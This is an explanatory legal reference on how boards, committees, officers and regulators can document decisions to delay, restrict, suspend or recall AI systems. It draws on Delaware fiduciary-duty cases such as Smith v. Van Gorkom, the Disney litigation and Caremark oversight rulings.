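# Procedural records that make a safety-motivated AI deployment halt defensible

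## What is a safety halt, and who can challenge one?

A safety halt is a decision to delay, restrict, suspend or withdraw an artificial intelligence system because of the harm it might do. A company's board, a committee, an officer or a government may make the decision. It usually hurts someone, such as customers who built products on the system or stockholders who counted on the revenue. Those people can demand reasons, sometimes in court, and the reasons most useful in defending the decision are the ones the decision-maker wrote down at the time. Lawyers use "the record" to mean the documents the decision-maker created at or before the decision that show what it knew, weighed and decided.

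Several halts took place in 2026. In June the AI developer Anthropic switched off two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US government order (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). In August its competitor OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In September OpenAI chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

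### Four forms of halt

A delayed release holds back a system the public does not yet use, and a pause in training does much the same at an earlier stage.

Restricted access leaves the system running but limits who may use it, how much, or for what. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper that proposes an incident response framework for the most advanced models, describes how developers can block or admit named users, cap the number of prompts, remove features such as fine-tuning (retraining a model for a particular task), or ban high-stakes uses. A developer can apply more than one form of halt to the same model. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing and then offered it first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

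Suspending a system means switching it off when it is already in use, with the intention of bringing it back. Recalling it means taking it out of service with no promise of return. *Deployment Corrections* groups both under "shutdown", which ranges from pulling a model off the market to destroying its data, and includes a moratorium that lasts until an independent review approves redeployment.

| Form | Who feels it at once | Main cost | Can the body undo it? |
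|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Staff, investors, customers waiting for the system | Late revenue, lost lead over competitors | Yes, by releasing, though the lost time is gone |
| Restricted access | Users outside the permitted group or use | Part of the revenue, complaints of unequal treatment | Yes, and in stages |
| Suspension | Every current user | Broken applications, lost trust | Technically yes, but customers may have left |
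| Recall | Every current user, and everyone who built on the system | The costs of suspension, with no end date | With difficulty, and not at all after destruction |

Legal terms do not match these distinctions exactly. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after it has reached deployers (the organisations that use it). A short suspension therefore seems to count as a recall. The same article defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Anthropic also described "recalling" Fable 5 while saying that it was working to restore access. A decision is less open to disputes about terminology if it states what stops, for whom and until when.

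A halt is disruptive mostly because people and companies depend on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and *Deployment Corrections* notes that neither had many downstream users by then. Fable 5, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. Switching off a widely used model can break other companies' applications, which, according to the paper, could lead to deaths in some industries. The paper also predicts that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will press harder against halts as dependence grows. An early halt therefore gives fewer people a grievance, but the body that orders it will often have less evidence of harm to show them.

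The table does not hold for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines, so delaying release is the only halt fully within its control. When OpenAI postponed such a model in July 2025 without setting a new date, its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). A body that delays an open-weight release can cite that irreversibility as a reason in itself.

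### Who can order one

In a company, the power to halt a deployment starts with the board of directors. Delaware's corporation statute places the business under the board's management or direction, and the board can delegate parts of this role to a committee or an officer. In this reference, "oversight body" means whoever holds the power to halt.

The best-known committee of this kind is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee had four members when O'Brien profiled its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety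 panel...* (2025). Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release.

In 2026, Kolter testified in the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay", and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony. An informal delay holds a model back just as a formal request does, but it may leave no vote or resolution to produce later as a record.

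Staff can also order a halt. The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Public authorities can also initiate a halt. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the June order against Anthropic. In the EU, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments in that dialogue to reduce the risk,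 and the Commission can make them binding. A systemic risk is one that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. Courts can order halts as well. A brief item from KFBK News Radio, *OpenAI Halts New AI Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), reports that Florida's attorney general was seeking an injunction to stop OpenAI's AI development until third-party safety measures were in place.

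All of this assumes that the developer can stop its system. A US bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

### Delaware and the duties of directors

American company law is mostly state law. When directors and stockholders disagree about how directors used their powers, courts generally apply the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. For many large companies that state is Delaware, where more than 2.28 million entities are registered, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Delaware Division of Corporations, *Annual Report Statistics*). OpenAI is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware (Delaware Public Media, 2025), which is why the attorneys general of both states reviewed its restructuring. Delaware also has a specialist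 Court of Chancery, where judges sit without juries, and decades of its rulings give directors a fair idea of what to expect.

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, meaning they hold their power for the benefit of others. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. A board that pulled its main product after a five-minute call, with no briefing and no questions, would be open to a claim that it breached this duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and not for a personal interest. A director who voted for the same halt while secretly holding a stake in a competitor would be open to a claim of disloyalty, even if the board had been well briefed. In a lawsuit, Delaware judges normally start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's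 interest.

Some AI developers have changed whose interests their directors must consider. OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other affected people and a stated public benefit. Under its commitments to Delaware, its directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit that controls it has no stockholders, and the Delaware Department of Justice says the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

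### How a stockholder sues

Suppose a halt costs a company a billion dollars and a stockholder thinks the directors acted carelessly. The company lost the money, so the claim belongs to the company, and the board would normally decide whether to bring it. Boards rarely sue their own members, but a derivative suit lets a stockholder bring the claim on the company's behalf.

The stockholder must have owned shares at the time of the decision and must keep them during the case. They must also either ask the board to sue or explain, with specific facts, why asking would be futile. Under a test that the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2021, the judge considers whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such a likelihood. If at least half the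 directors meet any of these conditions, the stockholder may go ahead without asking. Otherwise the board keeps control of the claim. Any damages go to the company, and the stockholder benefits only through the value of the shares.

Much of the dispute therefore takes place before anyone testifies. The stockholder needs specific facts at the start, and board minutes and papers are an obvious place to find them.

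### The other challengers

Customers who paid for a service that stopped would normally sue the company, not its directors, for breach of contract. The outcome depends on the contract's terms, which often let the provider suspend service for safety or legal reasons and often cap damages. Investors who bought shares or lent money may also have contractual rights, or may allege that the company misled the market about a launch date or a danger it already knew of. Such a securities claim challenges what the company told investors about the halt, and can succeed even if the halt was sound.

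When a government orders the halt, the challenger is the developer, which can ask a court to set the order aside. A US court will normally judge an agency's decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided.

People also attack oversight bodies for doing too little. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said of OpenAI's safety commitments, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit", Delaware Public Media reported. Stockholders can also sue directors for oversight liability, claiming that they ignored serious risks in bad faith. A board that does not halt a dangerous model can therefore still be sued.

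Some challengers can undo a halt without going to court. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The dismissal was not a safety halt, but a halt could be reversed in the same way if the staff who must carry it out refuse, or if executives threaten to leave. Politicians can pressure a regulator to lift an order. Whoever appoints the members of an oversight body can replace them with people who will vote differently.

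### Wise, authorised, or properly decided

People arguing about halts tend to conflate three questions: whether the halt was wise, whether the body that ordered it had the power to do so, and whether that body followed proper procedure in deciding.

If OpenAI's committee blocked a model that fell below every risk threshold in the company's own safety framework, whether that was wise would depend on how dangerous the model was and how much would be lost by delaying it. Experts might disagree about both for years. The committee appears to have the authority to block such a model, since its mandate expressly covers releases that the thresholds would permit. The limits of that authority are less clear. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that defines the committee's remit. Whether the committee decided properly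 depends on what its members read, whom they heard, whether they considered a narrower restriction, and whether anyone with a conflict of interest took part. The same group says it lacks details on when and why the committee used its powers, so outsiders cannot judge whether it decided properly in the past.

The answers can differ for the same halt. An engineer without authority might shut off a model that was dangerous. A board with full authority might guess correctly without reading anything. A careful committee might hold back a model that later turns out to be harmless, and in Delaware its members would generally be in a better legal position than the board that guessed.

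A record is most useful for defending the authority and procedure behind a halt. A resolution can cite the charter clause, committee mandate or statute that gives the body its power, and minutes and briefing papers can show how it reached its view. A record is less useful for defending the wisdom of the halt. It shows what the body knew at the time, which makes it harder for critics to judge the decision by what came out later, but it cannot make a poor judgement sound. This limits its use outside court, where customers, employees and politicians mostly argue about whether the halt was a good idea.

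## When is a decision to halt "informed" in law?

When a stockholder challenges a halt, a Delaware judge starts by presuming that the directors did their job. The stockholder must prove otherwise, and showing that the halt was a mistake is not enough. Unless someone alleges disloyalty, the dispute is mostly about how well the directors informed themselves before they voted.

### The business judgment rule step by step

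The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re the Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006) briefly sets out the steps. To rebut the presumption in the directors' favour, the stockholder must show that the directors breached their duty of care or loyalty, or acted in bad faith. If the stockholder shows this, the directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company and its stockholders. If not, the directors win, unless the decision was so irrational that it counts as waste.

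Entire fairness would be an awkward test for a halt because it suits deals, where a judge can ask whether the company got a fair price. A halt has no price and no counterparty, so the directors would presumably have to argue that the danger justified the cost to the company. If they lost the business judgment presumption, the dispute would therefore shift from how they decided to whether they decided wisely, and a procedural record helps less with that second question.

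The presumption covers only decisions. In the August 2005 trial opinion in the Disney case, the Chancellor (chief judge) of Delaware's Court of Chancery noted that directors who fail to act get no protection, although "a conscious decision to refrain from acting" can qualify. If a launch slips from month to month because the directors keep asking for more data and never vote, a stockholder could argue that they decided nothing. A short resolution to delay the launch would answer that argument.

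To show a breach of the duty of care, the stockholder must prove gross negligence. Directors have to consider "all material information reasonably available", but they are not liable for missing some of it through mere carelessness. Drawing on older cases, the Chancellor defined gross negligence as "reckless indifference" to the stockholders or deliberate disregard of them, or conduct "without the bounds of reason". Under another ruling cited in the opinion, the test is a wide disparity between the process the directors used and a rational one. A board that suspends a model without checking one customer's contract has probably been careless. It would be much closer to gross negligence if the board acted on a newspaper headline without opening its own engineers' test results.

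Judges are deliberately lenient when they review directors' decisions. The Chancellor quoted a predecessor, William Allen, who wrote that a judge may find a decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground to hold the directors liable, so long as their process was rational or they were trying in good faith to advance the company's interests. Allen thought judges and juries were ill-equipped to second-guess business decisions, and they seem even less equipped to do so when the decision depends on whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

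Another common justification for the presumption fits halts less well. Directors who had to repay the losses from failed projects would avoid risky ones, and stockholders generally want companies to take some risks. A halt gives up profit to avoid a risk. A stockholder's lawyer might argue that the presumption therefore shouldn't protect a halt, but it applies to business decisions in general, including cautious ones.

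Even a well-informed board cannot waste the company's assets. Waste means an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of sound judgment could think the company got enough in return. The Delaware Supreme Court reserves it for rare cases in which directors "irrationally squander or give away corporate assets". A halt is not really an exchange, so it fits better under a related test the court also mentions, whether the decision had any rational business purpose. Avoiding lawsuits, a regulator's order or a loss of customers' trust should be enough. A real safety halt seems unlikely to fail this test unless the directors knew the danger had passed and kept the product off for no reason.

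### Van Gorkom: two hours and no documents

The best-known case of directors failing the test concerned the sale of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In 1980 it had more tax credits than it could use, and its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, considered selling it. His finance chief, Donald Romans, had roughly estimated that a buyer could very easily borrow $50 a share and repay the debt from Trans Union's own cash flow, but that doing so at $60 would be very difficult. Van Gorkom chose $55 and proposed the sale to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to the price but wanted the board's answer within three days.

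In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Justice Horsey describes the meeting that followed. On a Friday, Van Gorkom called the directors to a special meeting at noon the next day. Only he and the company's president knew what it was about. He spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no written summary of the terms and no document supporting the price, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late to study. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the $55 price himself, or how he had arrived at it. Romans told them he thought $55 was within the fair range, but at the low end. Several directors said a lawyer warned them that they might be sued if they rejected the offer.

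The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent, even though the deal offered stockholders $17 a share more than the market price of about $38 and holders of almost 70% of the shares had voted for it. The ruling reversed the trial court, which had sided with the directors.

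The majority objected that the directors had judged the offer against the market price, even though they had thought for years that the market undervalued Trans Union. Nobody had valued the company as a whole. Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what the company was worth, and he told the directors so. None of them asked to see his study or asked why $55 was at the bottom of his range. They also did not learn that most of the senior managers, who had met an hour earlier, opposed the deal. The court did not require an outside valuation, since insiders who know the business can often value it better. It held the directors liable because they had no adequate valuation from anyone and did not ask for one.

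Another defence failed for lack of documentary evidence. The directors said they had approved the deal on condition that the company could accept a better offer, but Justice Horsey found no record of that condition in the minutes, the notes or the resolution. The directors also never produced the original agreement, and the court inferred that it would not have helped them.

The directors also pointed to their later meetings. The court accepted that a board can cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it properly and in time. But by the time this board discussed the deal at length, in January 1981, the company could not simply withdraw from its contract with Pritzker. A board that has halted a product is usually in a better position, because it can lift the halt at its next meeting.

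### Disney: a poor process that passed

Twenty years later, Disney's directors won their case even though their process also fell short. The company had hired the Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 and fired him 14 months later, with severance worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued, and one of their main claims was that the board's compensation committee had approved Ovitz's contract without knowing how much an early dismissal could cost.

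The four committee members met for about an hour and spent part of it on other business. The chairman, Irwin Russell, recalled that they discussed the contract for 25 to 30 minutes. They had a summary of its terms but not the draft. The pay consultant who had analysed it did not attend, though he was available by phone. Another member, Raymond Watson, testified that he had handed out spreadsheets showing what Ovitz's stock options might be worth. Two members could not remember seeing them, and the meeting's minutes did not mention them.

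The Delaware Supreme Court compared this with best practice, under which each committee member would have received a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz would get in every foreseeable situation. Someone who understood the spreadsheet would have explained it, and the committee would have attached it to the minutes. The court said there would then have been no basis for litigation over what the members knew.

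The Chancellor relied on testimony to fill the gap. He believed Watson about the spreadsheets and attributed the other members' failure to remember to the nine years that had passed. Russell's notes showed that the committee had looked at comparable contracts, and the telephone log of Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, supported his account of calling the directors before the hiring. The notes and the log were fragmentary, but they dated from 1995 and had not been written for a court.

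### What separated the two boards

| | Trans Union, 1980 | Disney, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Sale of the whole company for $734 million | One executive's contract, at a company with almost $19 billion in revenue |
| Notice | One day, with no stated purpose | More than a month, after a press release |
| Discussion | About two hours | About half an hour, plus earlier conversations |
| Papers | None | Summary of terms and, by Watson's account, spreadsheets |
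| Analysis | No valuation of the company | Two committee members and a consultant had modelled the pay |
| Senior managers | Opposed | Generally in favour |

In the Delaware trial opinion, the Chancellor put most weight on the size of the decision. The length of the meeting did not decide the matter, since the losing board met for longer. *Lessons from Disney World* (2005), a note by the law firm Dorsey, also concludes that a reasonable process depends on how much is at stake.

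For an oversight body, it matters at least as much that Russell and Watson had studied the contract at Disney and briefed the others. Two of the committee members did very little themselves and won because of that briefing. At Trans Union nobody in the room had studied the company's value, so nobody could brief the others. An AI company's board probably needs one or two directors who have questioned the people who ran the tests, and evidence that they explained the results to the rest. The other directors do not need to be able to read an evaluation report themselves.

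That evidence should cover each director. In Van Gorkom the court judged the directors as a group, but the Chancellor noted that courts in newer cases judge them individually. Minutes that record only that "the board" received a briefing do little to show that a director who joined the call late was informed.

### Exculpation, and what it leaves

After *Van Gorkom*, honest directors could owe stockholders very large damages for one badly prepared meeting. *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (Delaware Litigation, 2008) quotes law professor Stephen Bainbridge calling the case arguably the most important corporate law decision of the twentieth century. Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute, which lets a company add an exculpation clause to its charter, freeing directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. By 2005, according to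 the Disney trial opinion, the vast majority of Delaware corporations had one.

The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2006 that gross negligence alone is not bad faith, which requires something worse, such as consciously disregarding one's responsibilities. A board that halts a product after a grossly inadequate briefing may have breached only the duty of care. But if the directors knew they had no basis for deciding and did not care, a stockholder could allege bad faith.

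Officers get less protection than directors. Under the current Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a charter can also protect some senior officers, but not in a suit "by or in the right of the corporation". This includes derivative suits, which are the suits a costly halt is most likely to provoke. If a chief executive carelessly switches off the main product on her own authority, she could owe damages for a decision that would have cost the directors nothing if they had voted for it. Officers who can order a halt alone therefore have the strongest personal reason to record why they did so.

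Section 102(b)(7) also treats people as directors if the charter gives them the board's powers, as section 141(a) of the Delaware Code permits. An AI company could use this to protect the members of an outside safety panel that can halt a deployment. A panel that gets its power only from a contract or a company policy would probably not qualify. An exculpation clause also does not cover anything that happened before it took effect, which a young company might overlook.

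A poor record can still hurt directors whom the clause protects from damages, because the clause does not prevent injunctions. A stockholder could in principle ask a judge to set aside a halt that the board adopted without informing itself. The judge might hesitate to order the company to restart a possibly dangerous system, but be more willing to tell the board to reconsider.

Litigation is also expensive. In 2003 the Chancellor refused to dismiss the Disney case, ruling that the claims, if true, "warrant development of a full record". A 37-day trial followed, and the directors' victory became final in June 2006, more than nine years after the stockholders sued. The threat of such a long case gives a plaintiff leverage in settlement talks, and a weak claim settles for more when the documents cannot show early on that it is weak.

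A lawsuit can also damage the reputation of a defendant who wins. Eisner won on every count, but the opinion accused him of having enthroned himself as "the omnipotent and infallible monarch of his personal Magic Kingdom". A safety committee criticized this harshly might find it hard to get staff to accept its next halt, even if it had won its case.

### Which facts are material to a halt?

The firing of Ovitz is the closest thing to a halt in the Disney case. Disney accepted a large and certain cost, $130 million, to end a situation it expected to keep causing harm. Eisner had considered keeping Ovitz as president, moving him to another job or dismissing him, and had taken legal advice. The Chancellor found that Eisner knew the material information reasonably available and had weighed the alternatives. Eisner did not have to prove that keeping Ovitz would have cost more.

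When a board considers a halt, the finance department can say roughly what a suspension will cost per week, while the safety team may only be able to give a wide range for the chance of an accident. Directors have to find out what their own people already know about that risk before they act, but they do not have to remove the uncertainty.

Suppose a model earns $20 million a week, and engineers need three weeks to fix a flaw that lets users misuse it. Suspending it for that time would cost $60 million. A serious incident would cost the company $2 billion, and the safety team puts the chance of one during those three weeks at between 0.5% and 10%. The expected loss from leaving the model on is therefore between $10 million and $200 million. Suspension costs less than the expected loss if the chance is above 3%, which is well inside the team's range, so the board could reasonably suspend the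 model or leave it on.

Suppose the company could switch off only the feature that causes the problem, which would cost $12 million and remove four-fifths of the risk. On these figures, a full suspension is better than the narrower restriction only if the chance of an incident is above 12%, which is outside the team's range. The existence of the narrower option is the most important fact in the case, and a board that never asked about it would have missed it. The directors could still choose the full suspension, because the $2 billion counts only the company's own loss and they might worry about deaths, or because they might doubt that the restriction would work. A judge applying the business judgment rule would not redo the calculation, but the directors would be in a much stronger position if they had seen it.

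Directors can misread a figure if they don't know what it was produced to show. Romans produced his figures to answer a question about financing, but Trans Union's directors used them to judge value. A board could make the same mistake with a test in which experts spent a month trying to break a model's safeguards. If they succeeded, the result shows that an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of how many ordinary users will manage one, so someone should ask what the test was for. Someone should also question the revenue figure, since some customers will wait out a short suspension and others will leave for good.

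Which information is "reasonably available" depends on how much time the board has and whom it can reach. A board that must decide by Friday cannot wait for a six-month study, but it can usually question the engineer who ran the tests. Trans Union's directors had about 36 hours left before Pritzker's deadline, but did not ask whether the finance staff could value the company in that time. They also had no emergency to excuse them, whereas a board facing an active attack might.

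### Does the rule protect almost any halt?

A sceptical director could conclude that elaborate files are not worth the money. The presumption favours the board, gross negligence is hard to prove, the charter usually rules out damages, and almost nothing counts as corporate waste. Disney's committee won with a term sheet and thin minutes. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* describes that case as the closest Delaware courts have come since Van Gorkom to making disinterested directors pay after a trial. A dangerous model may also still be running while the papers are prepared.

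The sceptic is mostly right about directors' damages. But the casebook's comparison covers only cases that went to trial, so it leaves out settlements and the cost of defending the cases companies won. It also covers only directors, and officers who order halts have less protection.

The objection is stronger against long files than against short ones. A few pages on the company's value, and some questions to a man already in the room, might have saved Trans Union's directors from liability. The Disney judges wanted a spreadsheet attached to the minutes and some sign of how long the committee had discussed the contract. None of this would have taken long. For most halts, the equivalent is probably a page or two on the evidence, the cost, the narrower options and who explained them to whom. A recall of the company's main product needs a longer record, while a two-day pause of a minor feature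 may need only an email giving the reason.

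## Can directors be liable for failing to halt?

A stockholder can accuse directors of bad faith if they left a dangerous model running and either knowingly ignored the danger or never tried to learn about it. Lawyers call this oversight liability, or Caremark liability after the 1996 case that established it. The accusation is more serious than one over a badly prepared halt, which usually breaches only the duty of care. Directors rarely owe damages for breaching that duty, but no exculpation clause covers bad faith.

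These claims are hard to win. William Allen, the judge in that case, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein report in *2024 Caremark Developments* that the Court of Chancery historically dismissed nearly all such claims at the outset. More have survived in recent years, but a refusal to dismiss is not a finding of liability, because at that stage the judge assumes that the stockholder's specific factual allegations are true.

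### Two ways to fail at oversight

A stockholder can allege either that the directors set up no system for reporting serious risks to them, or that they had a system but consciously ignored the warnings, or red flags, that it produced. Vice Chancellor Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, traces both claims to Allen's opinion.

Caremark was a health-care company that paid large fines after employees bribed doctors to use its products. Its directors had taken no part in the bribery. Allen wrote that they still had to try, in good faith, to make sure information about such risks reached them. He wrote this while approving a settlement, and he thought the evidence against the directors was weak.

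In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the two routes to liability and held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. It treated that knowing failure as a breach of loyalty, so a director who tries to oversee a risk and does it badly is not liable on this ground. The bank in the case, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions, but it had compliance staff who reported to the board, and the court upheld the dismissal of the suit.

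### Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing

For years the doctrine seemed to threaten almost no directors, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in June 2019, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. A listeria outbreak in 2015 killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and needed emergency financing to survive.

The stockholder who sued Blue Bell's directors had obtained little evidence that the board ever discussed food safety. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019) explains that no committee was responsible for food safety, managers had no schedule for reporting on it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Managers had received warnings of contamination before the outbreak but had not passed them to the board. Because the directors never saw those warnings, the claim rested on the lack of a reporting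 system. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the trial judge's dismissal and let the suit proceed, calling food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out that Blue Bell was privately held, so an AI developer does not avoid the duty by staying private.

Later that year the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a claim against the directors of Clovis Oncology, whose prospects depended on an experimental lung-cancer drug. The rules of its clinical trial allowed the company to count only confirmed responses, but managers also counted unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look more effective. Clovis had a reporting system, but according to the complaint, the directors did nothing when its reports showed them that the figures included unconfirmed responses.

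The Boeing case of September 2021 used both routes and comes closest of these cases to a failure to order a safety halt. A 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The model stayed in service between the crashes. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found enough in the complaint to suggest that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags after it. The board had no committee for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. Zurn let the oversight claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers. The case then settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and many reforms, including a board safety committee.

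Some boards still have no reporting system. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a claim over Teligent, a bankrupt company, to proceed because the allegations came "about as close to an utter failure" as a case can. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed* quotes the passage.

### Officers owe the duty too

Stockholders of McDonald's sued its former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored warnings of widespread sexual harassment. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held for the first time that officers owe a duty of oversight, according to Willkie's *2023 Delaware Year-End Review* (2024). The duty covers the officer's own area of responsibility. At an AI company, a head of safety who received alarming test results and hid them from the board could breach it even if the directors knew nothing about them.

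The suit nevertheless failed. Once the directors learned of the harassment, the company rewrote its policy, hired outside experts, redesigned its training and opened a new hotline. The judge dismissed the claim against the directors that March because this response made bad faith implausible. An impartial board could then decide whether to sue the officer, so the stockholders could no longer bring that suit themselves. In practice, an officer is most exposed to a derivative suit when at least half the board is also compromised.

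### How much of a response is enough?

Two rulings from 2024 and 2025 had different outcomes, although both boards knew of a problem and both companies took a long time to fix it.

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, agreed in 2017 to change how it advertised and billed for its services. Its lawyer, a former enforcement attorney at the regulator, advised that it could wait to carry out its full compliance plan until the regulator confirmed it had no objection. The regulator never did, and later accused TransUnion of breaking the agreement. Among other things, it objected to the use of "may not" where the agreement suggested "not likely", and to a heading in 19.63-point type that should have been about 24-point. Board and committee papers showed that the directors had monitored the company's attempts to comply throughout. Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the case against the directors in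 October 2024, writing that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith."

The other company was Regions, a bank that charged customers illegal overdraft fees. In November 2019 its former deputy general counsel sent it a draft lawsuit alleging that the fees were illegal and that executives would not drop them until they found replacement revenue. The board had a law firm review the matter. According to the minutes, the head of the board's audit committee told the directors in December that changes would come within 14 to 18 months. Regions ended the fees in July 2021 and eventually paid $191 million.

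The directors argued that they had merely been slow. In *Brewer v. Turner*, Chancellor McCormick (2025) replied, "Everyone knows that delay can be intentional". She noted the regulator's finding that Regions kept charging the fees while it looked for other income. She also held that hiring a lawyer is not by itself an adequate response to a red flag. She let the claim proceed against the directors who were on the board when the warning came and, a month later, refused to certify an early appeal, as Reynolds (2025) reports. Regions could have switched the product off, and the directors allegedly put off doing so knowingly, to protect revenue. An AI board that postponed a legally required halt until after a profitable quarter would face much the same claim.

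### Boeing again

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, and the judge who had let the earlier case proceed dismissed the new one on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

The board's files had changed completely. The directors had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The stockholders used the resulting reports to fill 95 pages of their complaint with supposed red flags. Zurn repeated the defendants' line that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

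Zurn treats a warning as a red flag only if it reaches the directors and makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. The warning must also resemble the harm that followed. Reports about stray debris or poor control of tools did not count, because the stockholders had not linked either problem to the missing bolts. By the same reasoning, a report that a model helps users make biological weapons would do little to help a stockholder suing over a cyberattack.

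The ruling is generous to boards. Boeing staff had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and by 2023 the company's efforts had produced no "meaningful improvement". Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers had told the directors what they were doing about the problem. She also treated the fact that Boeing had sometimes postponed planned production increases as evidence that the board had set its targets in good faith. An AI company that has delayed a few launches for safety reasons, and kept the records, could use those delays in the same way to defend a decision to go ahead.

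In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden read Zurn as stricter with plaintiffs than McCormick was in the Regions case. The facts explain some of the difference, since McCormick could infer a deliberate choice to keep breaking the law for money and Zurn could not. But a board cannot be sure which approach its judge will take.

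### Does the law favour halting?

A reasoned halt is a business judgment, so if it turns out to be unnecessary, the directors are very unlikely to have to repay the money the company lost. If they ignore a danger they know about and people are hurt, they may face a claim that the company's charter does not protect them from. A director worried only about personal liability therefore seems to have good reason to halt.

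This asymmetry is much narrower than it looks, because a board that reads a warning, discusses it and decides to leave the model running has also made a business judgment. In the McDonald's case, the judge wrote that the law presumes directors choose their response to a red flag loyally and in good faith. The risk of liability comes from ignoring the warning, and directors can avoid most of that risk by seriously discussing the warning, whichever way they vote.

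Courts let directors take large business risks, but directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that would be. The distinction matters for AI because much of the feared harm would come from criminals misusing a model. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge reasoned that how much a company spends on stopping criminals is a business decision, unless a statute or regulation requires otherwise. He knew of no Delaware case that had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which a court might.

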